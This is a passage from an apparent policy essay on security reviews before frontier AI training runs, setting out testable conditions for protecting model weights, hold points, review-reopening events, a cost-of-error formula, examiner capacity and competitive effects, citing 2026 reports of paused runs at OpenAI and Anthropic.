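"The developer will strengthen its access controls" is a poor condition, because the two sides could argue for months about whether the developer had met it. These conditions are much harder to dispute:

| Condition | Test | Date | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No administrator can switch off two-person approval alone | An examiner tries it from each administrator's account | 26 April | Training doesn't start |
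| An office account gives no route to the checkpoints | The red team tries for ten working days to reach a dummy weight file | 30 April | Training doesn't start |
| Staff answer alarms at any hour | Five surprise alarms, two of them at weekends, each answered within 30 minutes | 30 April | Training doesn't start |
| Everyone with access has passed vetting | Examiners compare the vetting records with the live access list | 30 April | Anyone not vetted loses access |
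| The developer knows where every copy is | Examiners trace all the checkpoints saved so far | 31 May | Training pauses, and no new copies leave the cluster |
| No reader can copy a whole checkpoint, and at most 20 people have read access | Examiners export the live access list and try to copy a dummy file | 5 July | Training pauses, and the developer locks existing checkpoints in encrypted offline storage |

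The last two conditions are hold points during the run. Pausing the run is only part of the consequence of failing one, because a thief can still take checkpoints after the run has stopped. The examiners do the testing, because a developer losing $3 million a day on idle chips would be tempted to pass itself. They should agree to test within a few days of the developer saying it is ready, so that slow testing doesn't cause an expensive delay.

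Recent pauses had some of these features. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to extend its delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. That plan has a date and a consequence but no public test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused in August until it had moved them to environments that met its new standards. That rule didn't need a date, because the workloads stayed paused by default.

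OpenAI's rule for alarms is more precise. OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. An outsider could test compliance by timing the response. A developer also needs a reliable way to stop, and OpenAI says it can now halt a research workload's model outputs within 35 seconds of an instruction.

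### Events that reopen the review

Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major changes as well as at fixed intervals. In an assurance case, the reviewer can list in advance the events that would undermine each claim:

- **A new data centre or storage supplier** reopens the claims about copies, routes in and data leaving the network. The vetting claim also reopens if new people get access.
- **A breach or suspected copying** reopens every claim that should have prevented it. The developer reports it within a day, even if nobody has confirmed a theft.
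- **A larger run**, for example one using 25% more computing power than planned, reopens the forecast and possibly the security level.
- **A higher capability forecast** may bring a hold point forward. If tests in May suggest that the first dangerous checkpoint will arrive on 2 July, the July hold point moves to early June.
- **Wider access** reopens the claims about insiders. Examples are a new team, or an AI agent that gets permission to read checkpoints.

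The examiners can then repeat only the affected parts of the assessment. A developer that adds a backup site, for example, wouldn't have to prove again that it closes old accounts. Reporting an event may stop the run, so the reviewer can't rely on the developer to report every one. Examiners should therefore look for unreported changes when they return for each hold point.

### The cost of each mistake

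The reviewer can make two mistakes, approving weak security or delaying a developer whose security was good enough. Let p be the reviewer's confidence that the security is good enough, L the expected loss from approving a developer whose security isn't, and D the cost of a delay that would fix any weakness. Approval is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × L < D

Suppose weak security makes a theft ten percentage points more likely and a theft would do $10 billion of damage on average. L is then $1 billion. If the delay costs $100 million, the reviewer should approve only when more than 90% confident that security is adequate. In the earlier example of combined evidence, a clean audit and red-team test would meet that threshold if their errors were independent (94% confidence), but not if they shared a blind spot (83%).

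The reviewer should require less confidence for less dangerous models. If a theft would do $2 billion of damage, 50% confidence is enough. The required confidence should rise when checking costs less. If delaying the more dangerous model would cost $20 million, the reviewer needs 98% confidence, so a week of further tests can be worthwhile even when the developer's security is probably adequate.

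Nobody knows L accurately, and reviewers may misjudge it because some harms are easier to see than others. Drug regulators are often accused of being too cautious, since the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the people who died waiting for a good one. A reviewer of weight security could easily be too lenient, because a developer will complain loudly about a delay but a thief won't reveal that the weights have been copied.

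The law can also set the standard of proof by deciding who has to prove what. In October, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Politico's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

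That test would be far too strict for a review before training. The weights don't exist yet, so a reviewer could almost never show that harm from their theft was imminent. It makes more sense to require the developer to prove that its security is good enough, because the developer has the evidence. The reviewer would then count the untraced checkpoints in the example against the developer, without having to find a stray copy.

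### Do reviewers have the skill and the time?

Few people understand large AI clusters, and a developer's engineers will usually know more than the examiners. A persuasive assurance case could make this disadvantage worse, because inexperienced examiners may accept an argument when they can't find a flaw in it. Brundage and colleagues write that increasing the supply of auditors quickly without lowering their quality is among the most urgent problems, and they propose an accreditation scheme.

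The reviews would need few people, though. The review above takes 40 working days on site and perhaps 20 more for the later tests. If ten developers each start two large runs a year, that is 1,200 days of work, or about six full-time examiners. Even if the work needed five times as many examiners, a government could afford them.

Many of the tests are also simple, such as trying to copy a dummy file or setting off an alarm on a Sunday, and take more patience than skill. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Their subject is agreements between states, but the point also applies to a review of one company. Examiners who can't test a claim should record that it lacks evidence. If they pass it to meet a deadline, their approval will be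 very weak evidence that the developer's weights are secure.

### Do developers under looser rules gain?

A developer that waits for a reviewer may fall behind one that doesn't have to. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that this set the company back against its competitors. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

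Theft can also erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and better security makes it ten percentage points less likely that the rival steals the model. The better security then saves an average of 0.9 months of lead, which would justify a delay of up to about four weeks even if the stolen model never hurt anyone. A three-month delay would lose more lead than it saved, so the reviewer would have to justify it by the harm that thieves could do with the model. Hold points help because the developer in the example can still start on 3 May.

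This reply doesn't work against a domestic competitor that skips the security work but isn't trying to steal anything. OpenAI proposes shared standards under which developers would demonstrate their safeguards before reaching each new level of capability. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A developer that stayed out would keep the advantage it gets from skipping the work, so only a law covering every frontier developer in the country would remove that advantage.
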